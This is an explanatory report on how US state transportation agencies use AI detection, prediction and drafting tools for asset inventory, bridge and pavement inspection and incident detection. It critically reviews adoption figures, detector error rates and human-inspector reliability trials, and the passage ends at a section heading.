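# AI in transportation agencies: its uses in planning, asset monitoring and decision support, and when a human must make the final check

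## How transportation agencies make decisions, and where AI enters

Transportation agencies plan, build and maintain roads, bridges and the equipment along them. In the United States, state departments of transportation (DOTs) are responsible for most of the main highways. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) has the longest network of any state. *TxDOT's Blueprint for AI* (Kemp, 2025) puts its length at more than 80,000 centerline miles, which count a road's length once regardless of how many lanes it has. An asset is anything an agency owns and must maintain, such as a bridge, a stretch of pavement, a sign or a guardrail. No agency can afford to repair every asset as soon as it needs repair, so much of a DOT's work is checking the condition of its assets and deciding which to deal with first.

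Agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of that work. The software finds signs and cracks in photographs, forecasts how fast a road surface will wear out or what a project will cost, drafts documents and answers engineers' questions. Nearly all statewide AI policies require a person to review the results, according to a survey of practice written for Louisiana's DOT (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs*). How much that review can achieve depends on where in its decision-making the agency uses the software and what kind of output the person has to check.

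### One bridge, from inspection to repair

About every two years, an inspector visits an ordinary steel bridge that carries a state road over a creek. The inspector examines the deck, beams and supports, measures rust and cracks, and takes photographs. The inspector then gives each main part a condition rating on a national scale from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). If any main part is rated 4 or lower, the whole bridge is classified as "poor". The public can see these ratings too, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania still has many poorly rated bridges. But it's getting better* (2026) is a news story based on them.

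The ratings go into a database. A deterioration model in the bridge-management software uses them, along with other records of the bridge, to forecast how its condition will worsen. For example, it might forecast that beams rated 5 today will drop to 4 in six years. Staff then weigh the bridge against the agency's other spending needs, such as other bridges, worn pavement and a junction with frequent crashes. If the bridge ranks high enough, it goes into the Statewide Transportation Improvement Program, the list of projects that a state submits to its federal partners. In Texas, staff review thousands of projects for the list by hand, and TxDOT's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2026) attributes a 12% non-approval rate to mistakes and vague descriptions.

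Engineers then design the project, producing the plans, contract specifications and a detailed cost estimate so that contractors know what they are bidding on. After a crew repairs the beams, an inspector rates them again, and the agency uses the new rating to start its next round of decisions.

### Detections, predictions and generated drafts

AI can enter this chain at almost any step, and what it supplies changes along the way.

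| Step | What the agency settles | What AI can supply | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which assets exist, and where | Locations of signs, guardrails or crosswalks in road or aerial images | Detection |
| Inspection and rating | What state each asset is in | Cracks, potholes or faded markings in images | Detection |
| Forecast | How condition will change | Expected ratings in future years | Prediction |
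| Ranking and budget | Which assets get money first | Expected crashes, expected costs | Prediction |
| Design | What to build, and on what terms | Draft notes, schedules and contract wording | Generated draft |
| Repair | Who does the work, and when | A draft work order | Generated draft |

The table shows where AI could be used, which goes well beyond where it is used now. The work order, for instance, comes from a scenario that Egge and colleagues sketch for future systems. For bridges in particular, there is little evidence of current AI use in the upper rows. The same report says bridge condition is assessed by manual inspection, and none of the titles in its catalogue of AI uses concerns bridge inspection.

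A detection is a statement about what is there now, so someone can check a doubtful one by going to look. Many detections come from computer vision, software that recognises objects or damage in images, video or laser scans.

An engineer can check a prediction's inputs and how well the model did on past cases, but can't check the predicted outcome until it happens. If a model predicts that a bridge's beams will drop to a condition rating of 4 in six years, the agency won't know whether that is right for six years. If it repairs the beams before then, it will never know.

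A generated draft is text, or an answer to a question, from a language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. One page can contain dozens of separate claims, and the false ones read as smoothly as the true ones. Checking a draft means comparing each claim with the sources, which is easier if the software shows them. Hundreds of staff at Connecticut's DOT consult a chatbot every week, and Government Technology's *AI Lets State Transportation Departments Use Data More Fully* reports that a side panel shows the source documents next to each answer.

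Real products combine the three. TxDOT has linked data from more than 30 internal systems so that AI tools can gather the crashes, pavement scores and maintenance history of one location in seconds, a task that used to take staff hours. The engineer reads generated text, but a pavement score in it may have begun as a detection, and if that score is wrong, the text will repeat the error.

### How an early error travels

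The detection rate is the share of real defects or objects that an inspector or a system finds. If a bridge has 20 cracks and the software marks 18 of them, its detection rate is 90%. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, such as a shadow that the software marks as a crack. A system set to report more readily will usually find more cracks but also mark more shadows. Consultants built a model to map medians for Missouri's DOT, but it marked many areas that were not medians and missed some real medians, and the resulting inventory was too inaccurate to use.

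Human review is a person's check of an AI output before anyone acts on it. For example, an engineer might open each photograph in which software has marked a crack and confirm or reject the mark. Agencies often call this having a "human in the loop". Egge and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, to include control over what data the AI can access, review of outputs for inaccuracy and bias, and a judgment on whether the task needs AI at all. At an online meeting that the National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE) held for DOT staff in June 2025, Kyle Nelson, an information security officer at Michigan's DOT, asked for review by experts in the specific subject rather than a cursory look and automatic approval. NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025) records Nelson's comparison with bridge engineers, who would not want IT staff approving an AI-generated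 bridge design.

An expert who reviews only the photographs that software flags will not find the cracks it misses, however careful the review. Take a hypothetical but plausible case in which an agency has 10,000 bridge photographs, of which 100 show a crack. The software detects 90% of the cracks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,900 clean photographs, so it flags 90 real cracks and 495 false ones. An engineer checks all 585, finds that about 15% are real, and discards the rest. The false alarms take some hours to review but do no further harm. The ten missed cracks are among the 9,415 photographs that nobody opened. To find any of them, someone has to check a sample of the photographs the software passed as clean, or inspect the bridges by some other means.

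If one of those ten cracks is on the bridge over the creek, the beams get a 6 when they deserve a 4. The deterioration model starts from the 6 and forecasts many more years of acceptable service, which would be reasonable if the rating were right. The bridge then ranks below dozens of others and gets no money, so no designer opens its file. A reviewer who checked any one of the steps after the inspection against its inputs would find nothing wrong.

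A false detection is less likely to go uncorrected than a missed crack. If a false detection gets past review and moves the bridge up the list, engineers will probably examine the beams before they design a repair, and someone is likely to notice that the steel is sound. A missed crack does not prompt that examination, so the next chance to catch it is usually the next routine inspection. If the agency relies on the same software then, and the software still has trouble detecting that kind of crack, it may miss the crack again.

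Gaps in the records cause similar problems. Researchers who compared a deep-learning model (one built on many-layered neural networks) with Iowa DOT's traditional pavement forecasts found the newer model more accurate. According to Egge and colleagues, they also found that it can be sensitive to unrecorded maintenance, because the pavement then seems to improve for no reason.

### How far adoption has gone

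Figures on adoption are plentiful, but most of them measure something other than working systems.

The broadest survey comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), the state DOTs' own association, which presented it in July 2025. AASHTO counts 76 responses and 51 state DOTs across four regions. Asked for the most critical areas where AI could play a role, respondents most often chose traffic management and optimization (77.3%), data analysis (74.7%) and safety or incident detection (73.7%). AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Survey Reviews Impact of AI on Operations* also gives their worries:

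- data quality and availability, 76%
- security, 69.3%
- reliability, 61.3%
- lack of a skilled workforce, 56%
- implementation costs, 47%

These are opinions about where AI might help, so the 77.3% is not the share of states that run AI traffic systems. The percentages also fit whole numbers of people out of 75 or 76, not agencies out of 51, so the survey seems to have counted a state once for each answer it sent in. The survey covered operations, the day-to-day running of traffic, so it offers little evidence about bridges or budgets.

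Attendees at the June 2025 meeting answered more concrete poll questions. Of 29 respondents, two reported a finished AI strategy, 14 a strategy in development and 13 none. Ten reported a published AI policy, seven were working on one and 12 had none. NOCoE treats these as counts of agencies, though only 28 agencies attended, and those that sent people to a meeting on AI were probably keener on it than most. Fifteen of 20 respondents said their organization offered no AI training. A July 2025 study for Wisconsin's DOT, *Artificial Intelligence in Transportation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), similarly concluded that adoption by public agencies was still at a relatively early stage. These findings are now well over a year old, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

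The more recent Louisiana report, from January 2026, is an attempt to list actual uses. Egge and colleagues spent most of 2025 on it, working for a consortium of southeastern states. They searched industry and academic publications, took referrals from agencies and vendors, drew on their own earlier projects, interviewed practitioners in a few states and approached eight DOTs for details of costs and risks. They write that the report describes more than 60 current uses within state DOTs, but that figure is far too high as a count of AI systems at work there. The catalogue's index has 40 entries. Nine belong entirely to cities or counties, among them Detroit, Portland and Sullivan County, New York, and at least two are university research. The catalogue also includes the Missouri median map, an intention to use AI to review design packages in Texas, and a sign-recognition model that Washington's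 DOT tested but did not fully deploy.

Egge and colleagues, who compiled the list, are consultants at High Street Consulting Group, which did the work behind four of the entries: the guardrail and crosswalk inventories in Nebraska, the Missouri medians and a cost model in Wisconsin. The firm sells such projects, so it benefits if they look useful, but the report openly describes the failure in Missouri. It also discloses that AI helped write parts of the text, which people then reviewed.

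Defining AI is another difficulty. According to the report, asset-management software has for decades used machine learning to predict deterioration, yet no state has openly and widely adopted AI for deterioration modelling. Both claims can be true if "AI" means only the newer methods. But Georgia's official definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward objectives set by humans, and by that definition most DOTs adopted AI long ago.

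Texas publishes enough detail to distinguish finished work from plans. TxDOT has a list of over 200 candidate uses, and its January 2026 plan describes 15 entries as completed, 14 as in progress and nine as planned. Of the 15 completed entries, four are proofs of concept, one is a training course and one is a staff discussion forum. Eight of the remaining nine are working tools for office tasks such as handling invoices, user accounts and purchase orders, and several of these use scripted automation that involves little AI in the modern sense. The ninth, an incident-detection system in Austin, monitors the road. The uses closest to the bridge example, such as cost estimation, drafting of design documents and checks on the statewide project list, are all listed as in progress or planned.

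Even the plan's finished items need a careful read. Its summary lists more than 940 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant as deployed, but the detailed entry lists 648 issued and 300 more requested. "AI is no longer experimental at TxDOT," the agency's executive director says in AASHTO Journal's *TxDOT Updates Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. That is fair for invoices, where the agency estimates a saving of 22,000 staff hours a year, but premature for decisions about roads and bridges.

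TxDOT's rules require humans to validate AI outputs. Between October 2024 and November 2025, its risk group assessed more than 30 AI tools and rated them all low risk, with human review as the main safeguard, so those ratings depend heavily on that review. One project in progress already loosens the rule. It will automatically process invoices that perfectly match their purchase orders and receipts, and staff will see only the exceptions. This may well be sensible for invoices, but, as with the 585 photographs, nobody will look at what the software has passed.

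A $100,000 national project due to finish in May 2027 may provide better evidence. The Transportation Research Board's listing for it, *Documenting Implemented AI Tools in State and Local DOTs*, starts from the view that the field still needs independent data on tools in use. However, the project's stated objective is to capture successful cases, so it might leave out projects like Missouri's medians.

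## Detection: finding assets, damage and incidents in images and sensor data

A detector is computer-vision software that locates certain things in an image or laser scan. Transportation agencies use detectors to list their assets, assess the condition of those assets, and spot crashes as they happen. How well detectors work depends on what the agency wants to find, how rare it is, and how the agency will use the results.

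### From photographs to a map

After a safety recall, Nebraska's DOT needed to replace guardrail end pieces from one manufacturer, but it had no up-to-date record of where they were. But like many DOTs, it sends a van along its highways to measure the pavement, and in 2019 the van's forward-facing camera took about 2.5 million images. A case study in the National Academies' *Implementing and Leveraging Machine Learning at State Departments of Transportation* (2024) describes how consultants used these images to build an inventory.

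The consultants began by labelling the guardrails and attenuators (end pieces that absorb the force of a collision) in about 1,500 images. The model learns from these labels what counts as a guardrail, so someone has to decide the unclear cases in advance. Loos, Egge and Batista (2024), in *Data Acquisition and Processing Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, give the rules they used for Missouri's map of highway medians. Under these rules, a median runs between the shoulders, the ground under a bridge does not count as median, and a bridge's shadow does not mark a boundary.

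During training, the model predicts where the guardrails are in a labelled image. The training program measures how far the prediction is from the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Missouri's model went through its training images 50 times. Developers also hold some labelled images back for testing, because a model can score very well on images it trained on and still fail on new ones.

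Each detection comes with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which ranks detections from more to less likely. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a detected guardrail is really there only if someone has compared scores with actual results and found that they match. The agency or its vendor picks a threshold, and the software reports whatever scores above it.

Nebraska's system used three models in sequence. The first found guardrails and passed on the cropped images. The second sorted them into crash cushions, Type 1 attenuators and Type 2 attenuators, and the third sorted the Type 1 attenuators among five kinds of end cap. On validation images the models were 97%, 85% and 95% accurate. A Type 1 attenuator appears on the map with the right label only if all three models are correct. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 78%. The real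 figure may be higher, since a van usually photographs the same guardrail several times as it approaches, but it is unknown because the project had no official plan for evaluating accuracy.

The last step is placing each object on a map. The van's GPS records only where the camera was, so the software has to estimate how far away the object is and merge repeated sightings of it into one. Laser scanning (lidar) makes this easier because it measures distances directly, though driving a scanning vehicle over a whole network is expensive. Idaho's transportation department hired the company Cyclomedia in 2020 to do that. According to Egge and colleagues, the resulting inventory covers 28 types of asset and more than 300,000 points and lines, including signs, lights and mileposts. Those figures don't measure how many signs the survey missed.

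Nebraska's inventory cost little, though sources disagree on the amount. The National Academies report a budget of $25,000, while Egge and colleagues, whose firm did the work, report about $60,000 and ten weeks. The alternative was for maintenance staff to compile the list by hand. The National Academies also note that Nebraska's staff understood the technology's limits and set a fairly low bar for success.

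They were similarly modest about a second project, an inventory of marked crosswalks. The van's camera often missed crosswalks on side streets at junctions, so the team left those out from the start. Software found candidates, and the consultants then checked every location against aerial images and assigned each crosswalk's type by hand. This was manageable because the final list had only 1,303 crosswalks.

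### Rare defects and the choice of threshold

Most bridge beams aren't cracked and most guardrails aren't bent. This makes a detector's alarms much less reliable than its test scores suggest.

In the earlier example, 1% of 10,000 bridge photographs showed a crack. The software found 90% of the cracks, but only about 15% of its alarms were real. Raising the detection rate to 95% barely changes that share if the software still wrongly flags 5% of the clean images. The agency then gets 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 16% of the alarms are real, and the software still misses 5 cracks.

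The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of images that show a defect, d is the detection rate and f is the share of clean images that the software wrongly flags. The software determines d and f, but p depends on the road network. If a vendor tests the same detector on a collection in which half the images show defects, 95% of its alarms will be real. That percentage will be much lower on an agency's own network, where defects are rarer.

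The next table shows what moving the threshold does, using invented but plausible figures for the same 10,000 images.

| Threshold | Defects found | Defects missed | False alarms | Images to check | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 2,079 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 179 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 86% |

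Staff will probably prefer the setting in the bottom row, since nearly every alarm they open is real, but it leaves 40 defects unreported. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 finds four more defects and adds 1,489 images to review. At ten seconds an image, that is about four hours of work, or an hour per defect. An hour is worth spending to find a crack in a bridge beam, but not a slightly faded crosswalk. The right threshold therefore depends on how serious a missed defect would be, which the agency knows better than the vendor that chose the default.

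### Why Missouri could not use its median map

Missouri's DOT measures its median mowing and cleaning by area, but it had no inventory of the medians. Loos and colleagues set out to make one from aerial photographs with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, which existed only for the southern half of the state. They identified 2,369 square tiles, each 1.5 kilometres across, that contained divided highway, and trained a model to mark the medians pixel by pixel.

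The model reached a mean pixel accuracy of 99.4%, but medians fill only about 1% of the tiles. If pixel accuracy means the share of pixels labelled correctly, a model that marked no medians at all would have scored about 99%. The 1% figure assumes that medians cover 48 million square metres, as Egge and colleagues wrote. Loos and colleagues had earlier put the total at 48 million square feet, but metres must be closer to the truth, because 48 million square feet spread along that much highway would make the average median little more than a metre wide.

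The more useful figure is 93%, the average share of the median area that the model got right. The model often mistook gore areas (the wedges of ground or pavement where a ramp leaves the highway) for medians. It also had trouble with narrow medians. A median one metre wide is three pixels wide in the original photographs and only about two after the team shrank the images for training.

An analyst could delete the false medians fairly quickly, but finding the missing ones was much harder because it required a painstaking review of the entire network. Loos and colleagues estimated that finding and correcting the errors would take six to nine months, while an analyst could draw the whole inventory by hand in a year. Drawing it by hand would have cost about $61,000 in salary. The pilot cost $80,000, and correcting its errors at the same salary would bring the total to between $110,000 and $126,000,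 roughly double the manual cost.

Even a corrected map would have been imprecise, because an error of a few pixels shifts a boundary by a metre or more. Engineers generally want images twice as sharp. The DOT also could not have used the map to answer its original question, how many acres it has to mow, because the consultants had left out road shoulders, which need mowing too. They did so to make the project more likely to succeed technically.

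Loos and colleagues still thought the map was good enough for rough maintenance costs or some safety analysis. They attributed the poor value mainly to the project's small scale. Labelling and training cost about the same whether the model processes ten thousand images or a million, and Missouri needed this inventory only once. They suggest that machine learning is worth its cost only when a decision is repeated at least 10,000 times. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consider the Accuracy Required, Scale of Application, and Nature of the Decision* (2025) gives other agencies the same figure. The figure is a rule of thumb from two pilots, and models that need fewer hand-labelled examples would lower it.

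Private firms spread the cost of training AI models over many customers, which Egge and colleagues consider the most successful way to build inventories with AI. But California's DOT told the National Academies that commercial systems can lack transparency. An agency has more reason to test a model if it can't see how the model was trained.

### Counting signs and judging their condition

A model only has to recognize signs to count them, but to judge their condition it also needs a standard for how faded is too faded. The people who label the training images may not agree on that standard.

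A study for Utah's DOT measured the difference. Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati (2026), in *Benchmarking Computer Vision-Based Approaches to Derive Engineering-Oriented Condition*, trained two current detection models, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, on highway images from a camera on a vehicle's roof. They scored the models with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × (detection rate × share real) ÷ (detection rate + share real)

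A model gets a high F1 score only if both numbers are high. In the worked example above, the detection rate is 95% but only 16% of alarms are real, so F1 is about 28%.

YOLO11 identified the type of sign fairly well, with an F1 of 84% for regulatory and guide signs and 76% for warning signs. For fading, YOLO11 scored 67% and RT-DETR 50%. For missing letters or symbols, YOLO11 scored only 20% and RT-DETR 24%, partly because missing letters look a lot like delamination, in which the sign's surface layer peels away, and a single sign often has both.

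The models also graded the peeling poorly. Pandey and Zaker Esteghamati first used three classes: none, less than 25% of the sign, and more than 25%. Both models scored 25% on the worst class, which would matter most to a maintenance crew. Both reached 68% when the researchers asked only whether a sign was peeling, but a crew couldn't use that answer to decide which signs to replace first.

Detection of rare damage was difficult even to test because the test images contained only three broken signs, so a single mistake would change the detection rate by 33 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the quality and definition of the labels mattered more than the choice of model. They recommended that a committee of engineers and inspectors agree on how to define each defect before anyone labels more images.

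Washington's DOT sponsored a similar system. The University of Washington's *Automated Traffic Sign Recognition Using Computer Vision and Deep Learning* describes four modules that detect signs in road video, track each sign from frame to frame, assess its condition and add it to an inventory. The condition module uses features related to how well a sign reflects headlights back to the driver, and it reached 93.56% accuracy. This figure can't be compared directly with Utah's F1 scores, because accuracy can be high even when a system finds no bad signs. For example, if 90% of signs are in good condition, a program that labels every sign good is 90% accurate.

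Washington's DOT tested the system but did not fully adopt it. Egge and colleagues say that custom models often stall after a pilot because accurate ones cost a lot to train and are hard to integrate with an agency's other systems, though the DOT may have had other reasons.

### Potholes and cracks in steel

Some damage is easier to detect largely because it is bigger. A pothole might be 30 centimetres across and several centimetres deep, so it covers many pixels in a photograph from a passing vehicle, and a laser scanner can measure its depth. A fatigue crack, which grows in a steel beam as traffic repeatedly loads the beam, can be a tenth of a millimetre wide or less.

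A drone with a 24-megapixel camera takes photographs of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels. For a crack a tenth of a millimetre wide to cover three pixels, each photograph can show only about 20 by 13 centimetres of steel. A bridge with 1,000 square metres of steel surface would need at least 37,500 photographs. If the software wrongly flags 5% of them, someone has to check nearly 1,900 false alarms for one bridge. Flying farther away reduces the number of photographs, but the crack then covers only a pixel or less.

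Sharper cameras help find cracks in a steel bridge only if the cracks are visible. Paint, rust and dirt can cover a crack, and it can close up when no truck is on the bridge. Scratches, weld edges and rust stains can look like cracks in a photograph. An inspector within arm's reach can clean the steel, change the angle of the light or apply a dye that seeps into the crack, although inspectors miss cracks too.

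Researchers commonly test drone crack-detection software against labels that people drew on the same photographs. A detection rate of 95% then means that the software found 95% of the cracks that people had marked, and it doesn't count cracks that the camera failed to capture. A stronger test compares the software's results with an inspector's examination of the same beams by hand, and uses bridges that supplied none of the training images.

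Pavement is moderately difficult to assess. Potholes are easy to detect, but joints, tar lines and tree shadows resemble cracks. Pavement ratings usually depend partly on the severity and extent of the cracking, so the software has to make the same kind of judgment as with peeling signs. Software that finds nearly all the cracks can still put a whole road in the wrong category if it measures them as slightly too narrow.

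San Jose, California, has mounted cameras on street sweepers to look for potholes. City staff confirmed that the system correctly identified them 97% of the time, Fortune (2025) reported. This probably means that staff checked the potholes the system reported and 97% were real. If so, crews will rarely make a wasted trip, but the figure doesn't show what share of the city's potholes the system finds. To measure that, staff would have to survey some streets themselves and compare their list with the system's.

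### Roads unlike the training images

A detector learns from whatever its training images have in common, including features unrelated to damage. If all the photographs of cracks show dry, pale concrete in summer, the model may do poorly on dark asphalt in winter. A new camera, a different mounting height or a low sun can also make it less accurate. For this reason, Washington's researchers built a new set of training images to match their state's signs and roads.

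Utah's results show that a model's scores can drop on new images even when they come from the same dataset. Both models reached an F1 of 75% for fading on the validation images, which developers use while they tune a model. On the separate test images, YOLO11 fell to 67% and RT-DETR to 50%. Because all the images came from Utah, the test is weak evidence of how either model would perform in another state. The study's abstract gives the 75% validation score, but an agency comparing products should ask for test scores.

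In the example of 10,000 images, suppose the detection rate falls from 95% to 70% on unfamiliar roads and the share of clean images wrongly flagged rises from 5% to 10%. The agency now gets 1,060 alarms, of which 70 are real, and misses 30 defects instead of 5. Staff will notice the extra false alarms but not the 25 extra misses. If they raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, they will miss even more defects.

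Spot checks of the images that the software passed as clean are of limited use. At the 95% detection rate, the software passes 9,410 images, 5 of which contain a defect. If an engineer opens 300 of these at random and finds nothing wrong, the engineer can be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of the passed images contain a defect. There could still be more than 90 defects among the unopened images. To show that there are no more than about five, the engineer would have to open several thousand images.

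Starting from known defects is much more efficient. An agency can collect 100 images of damage that its own inspectors have confirmed on its own roads, keep them from the vendor, and see how many the software finds. If it finds 95, the true detection rate for that kind of damage is probably between 89% and 98%. The agency can measure the false-alarm rate on a separate batch of local images without damage. It should repeat the test when the vendor updates the model or the cameras change, because the old result may no longer apply.

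Staff from eight state DOTs discussed buying such products at a meeting in St. Louis in June 2023. Loos and colleagues recorded their advice, which included learning a product's geographic and temporal limits and insisting that vendors fix existing faults before adding new features.

### Cameras that pass the same guardrail every day

Price has limited how often agencies can survey their roads. *Machine Vision for Asset Management*, a project summary for Minnesota's DOT, found that most commercial services charged by the mile for a one-time assessment. At those prices, continuously monitoring the whole system would not have been reasonable.

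Hawaii's DOT and the University of Hawaiʻi are giving volunteer drivers 1,300 free dashcams, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *DOT seeks more Kauaʻi, Maui, Big Island drivers* (2026). The cameras upload images of the road ahead to Blyncsy, a company whose AI looks for places that need repair. The Hawaii Department of Transportation's slide presentation *Eyes on the Road* (2025) lists plans to check for guardrail damage every 12 hours over an average of 330 miles of road, and for large debris every week. Software would send the findings directly to the state's maintenance system.

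Repeated passes can make up for a mediocre detector. Suppose that on each pass the software spots a damaged guardrail only half the time and wrongly flags an undamaged one 1% of the time. If the errors on each pass are independent, five passes give it a 97% chance of flagging the damaged guardrail at least once. If the agency waited for two flags in five passes before sending anyone, it would catch 81% of the damaged guardrails and send someone to only about one in a thousand undamaged ones.

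This works for errors that come and go, such as glare or a truck blocking the view. If bushes hide the damage, or the model has never learned to recognise that kind of dent, more passes don't help. Volunteers also drive some roads far more than others. Blyncsy's chief executive told the news agency UNB that the company examines every guardrail in the state every day, a stronger claim than the one in the DOT's own slides.

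UNB reports that Hawaii paid $3.9 million in 2024 to settle a lawsuit over a driver who died after hitting a guardrail that had been damaged for 18 months. If cameras had passed the guardrail every day, even a poor detector would probably have flagged the damage in that time. But a detector could have sped up the repair only if the delay came from not knowing about the damage.

### Live incidents, where a person can look at once

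False alarms are much less of a problem in live incident detection than in bridge inspection, because a traffic operator can check an alarm in a few seconds when a camera covers the spot.

TxDOT's Austin District uses a system from the company Rekor that combines data from roadside cameras and sensors with data from navigation services and vehicles (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2025). TxDOT says in its strategic plan that the system significantly reduced the time before operators learn of crashes, stalled vehicles and debris, but gives no figures. The trade association ITS America (2025) published figures from Rekor showing 159% more incidents detected, a median detection time 8.4 minutes faster, and clearance 44 minutes faster. It also reports that 83% of the detected incidents matched ground truth, an independent record of what happened.

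About one alert in six had no match, which is tolerable when checking is this easy. Even if every unmatched alert was false, the district would learn of about twice as many real incidents as before. The 83% match rate doesn't account for incidents the system missed, although drivers will still report many of those by phone.

The 44-minute drop in clearance time calls for more caution. Detecting a crash eight minutes sooner can't by itself clear the road 44 minutes sooner, so something else must have changed, possibly the mix of incidents. If a district used to record 100 crashes that took 90 minutes each to clear, and now also records 159 stalled cars that take 30 minutes each, its average falls from 90 minutes to 53 even though no crash is cleared faster. A TxDOT official in Austin has also cited the 44 minutes, along with a 29% drop in secondary crashes, which are crashes that result from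 an earlier one. Planetizen's *Traffic Tech is Helping Texas Curb Road Deaths* (2024) repeats both numbers. A fair test would compare crashes of similar severity before and after, and include nearby roads without the system.

In Fort Worth, video software alerts the traffic centre, and an operator can then post a warning on signs upstream, according to TxDOT's *Optimize ITS infrastructure to detect freeway incidents*. Some Texas systems now warn drivers without waiting for an operator. In Houston, Click2Houston (2025) watched Rekor's system detect a car with a blown tire and, within seconds, simultaneously alert the traffic centre and send warnings to nearby drivers' navigation devices. Drivers would receive a false warning before an operator had checked the camera, and some might slow down unnecessarily.

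## How reliable human inspection is

Inspectors miss defects too, so crack-detection software should be compared with what inspectors actually find. American agencies regulate inspectors' training and certification, but they rarely test how many defects a certified inspector can find. Two large trials have tested this, one by the federal government and one by Purdue University in Indiana.

### Several ratings for the same bridge

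*Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) reports a trial by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which sets the national standards for bridge inspection. FHWA sent 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies to seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. The trial covered ten tasks, six of them routine inspections that end in condition ratings. All the inspectors had the same tools and instructions, yet together they gave each bridge part an average of four or five different ratings. From that spread, FHWA predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two.

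If a bridge's beams have an average rating of 5 and the ratings follow a bell curve with that spread, roughly a third of inspectors would rate the beams 4 or lower, which would classify the bridge as "poor". Two inspectors can differ by two points just by judging the same rust differently, as large a difference as the missed crack made in the earlier example of the bridge over the creek, where it turned a 4 into a 6. FHWA suspected that the rating definitions were not precise enough, and observed that inspectors generally did not assign ratings systematically. Software trained on past ratings would learn from these inconsistent labels, a problem that Utah's researchers also had with faded signs.

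In two other tasks, inspectors examined a bridge in depth, using a lift where needed. They correctly identified signs of cracking in only 3.9% of weld inspections. In many in-depth inspections, they found nothing that a routine visit would have missed. Inspectors who worked more thoroughly were more likely to find the weld cracks, and flashlight use and comfort with heights also seemed to matter.

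Inspectors also had difficulty assessing concrete. FHWA asked 22 teams to estimate how much of a bridge deck had delaminated, meaning that a layer of concrete had separated beneath the surface. Inspectors typically find such areas by tapping the deck and listening for a hollow sound. Only six teams came within five percentage points of FHWA's own measurement.

The 3.9% comes from a few welds on particular bridges 25 years ago, so it is not a national detection rate. It also does not show how large a crack must be before inspectors usually find it.

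### Reading a probability of detection curve

A probability of detection curve shows how the chance of finding a defect rises with its size. To produce one, researchers send inspectors past cracks of known length, record each crack as found or missed, and fit a curve to the results. A common formula is:

P(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + (a50 ÷ a)^k)

Here a is the crack's length, P(a) is the chance that an inspector finds it, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Inspectors find half the cracks of length a50, where the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. They find nine in ten cracks at the 90% length, a90.

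Inspectors miss one in ten cracks of the 90% length, and they find some cracks much shorter than the 50% length. Engineers use these figures to decide what damage to assume after an inspection finds nothing. Guidance on the website of AFGROW, a program that predicts crack growth in aircraft, tells designers to assume that visual inspection of an assembled aircraft could have missed a 2-inch crack. They can then calculate whether a crack of that size could become dangerous before the next inspection.

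The 90% length is an estimate, and a different group of inspectors would produce a different one. Engineers therefore usually want a 95% confidence limit on it, which is a longer length that allows for the chance that the trial's inspectors did unusually well.

### Thirty inspectors and 70 cracks

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) reports how well 30 inspectors found cracks in 147 painted specimens. The specimens contained 70 known cracks, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches long. Purdue researchers hung the specimens about 25 feet above the ground from a frame that imitated a steel highway bridge. Inspectors worked from a lift, under a wooden deck that blocked the light and around braces that got in their way. Thirteen worked for Indiana's DOT, 12 for private firms, and the rest for Illinois's DOT or federal agencies.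 They took just over four hours on average.

The average inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best found 60 and the worst 22. Inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a 1-inch crack and a 90% chance of finding a 5.5-inch (14-centimetre) one. With those two lengths, k in the formula above is about 1.3, which gives a 71% chance of finding a 2-inch crack and an 80% chance of finding a 3-inch one.

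The results varied too much for the researchers to calculate a 95% confidence limit. Three inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones, and excluding them lowers the crack length detected 90% of the time from 5.5 inches to 4.5 inches. The 5.5-inch figure is still the better guide for agencies, which can't exclude such inspectors from their own results.

The type of crack mattered as well as its length. Twenty-three of the 30 inspectors found the smallest crack, which was at a rivet hole, but none found a 3¼-inch crack along a weld. Inspectors found cracks at rivet holes about 16 percentage points more often than other types, regardless of length. Rivet-hole cracks also made up 17 of the 24 cracks in the shortest group and none of the 34 longer than about 2.5 inches. The overall curve therefore probably overstates how well inspectors find short weld cracks.

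Inspectors also reported an average of 90 cracks that weren't there, with individual counts ranging from 14 to 268. About a third of the average inspector's reports were correct. This slightly understates their accuracy, because the false reports include places that inspectors marked only as possible cracks for follow-up. The inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks, whereas a detector set to a lower threshold would do both.

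The trial had two other parts, which the researchers stopped after 11 inspectors. From the ground, inspectors found an average of 4% of the cracks, though the beams hid some of them completely. At close range on weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust, they found 11%. The 11% figure is probably too low for real bridges, because without traffic to move the specimens, rust gradually covered their cracks.

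### Experience explained little

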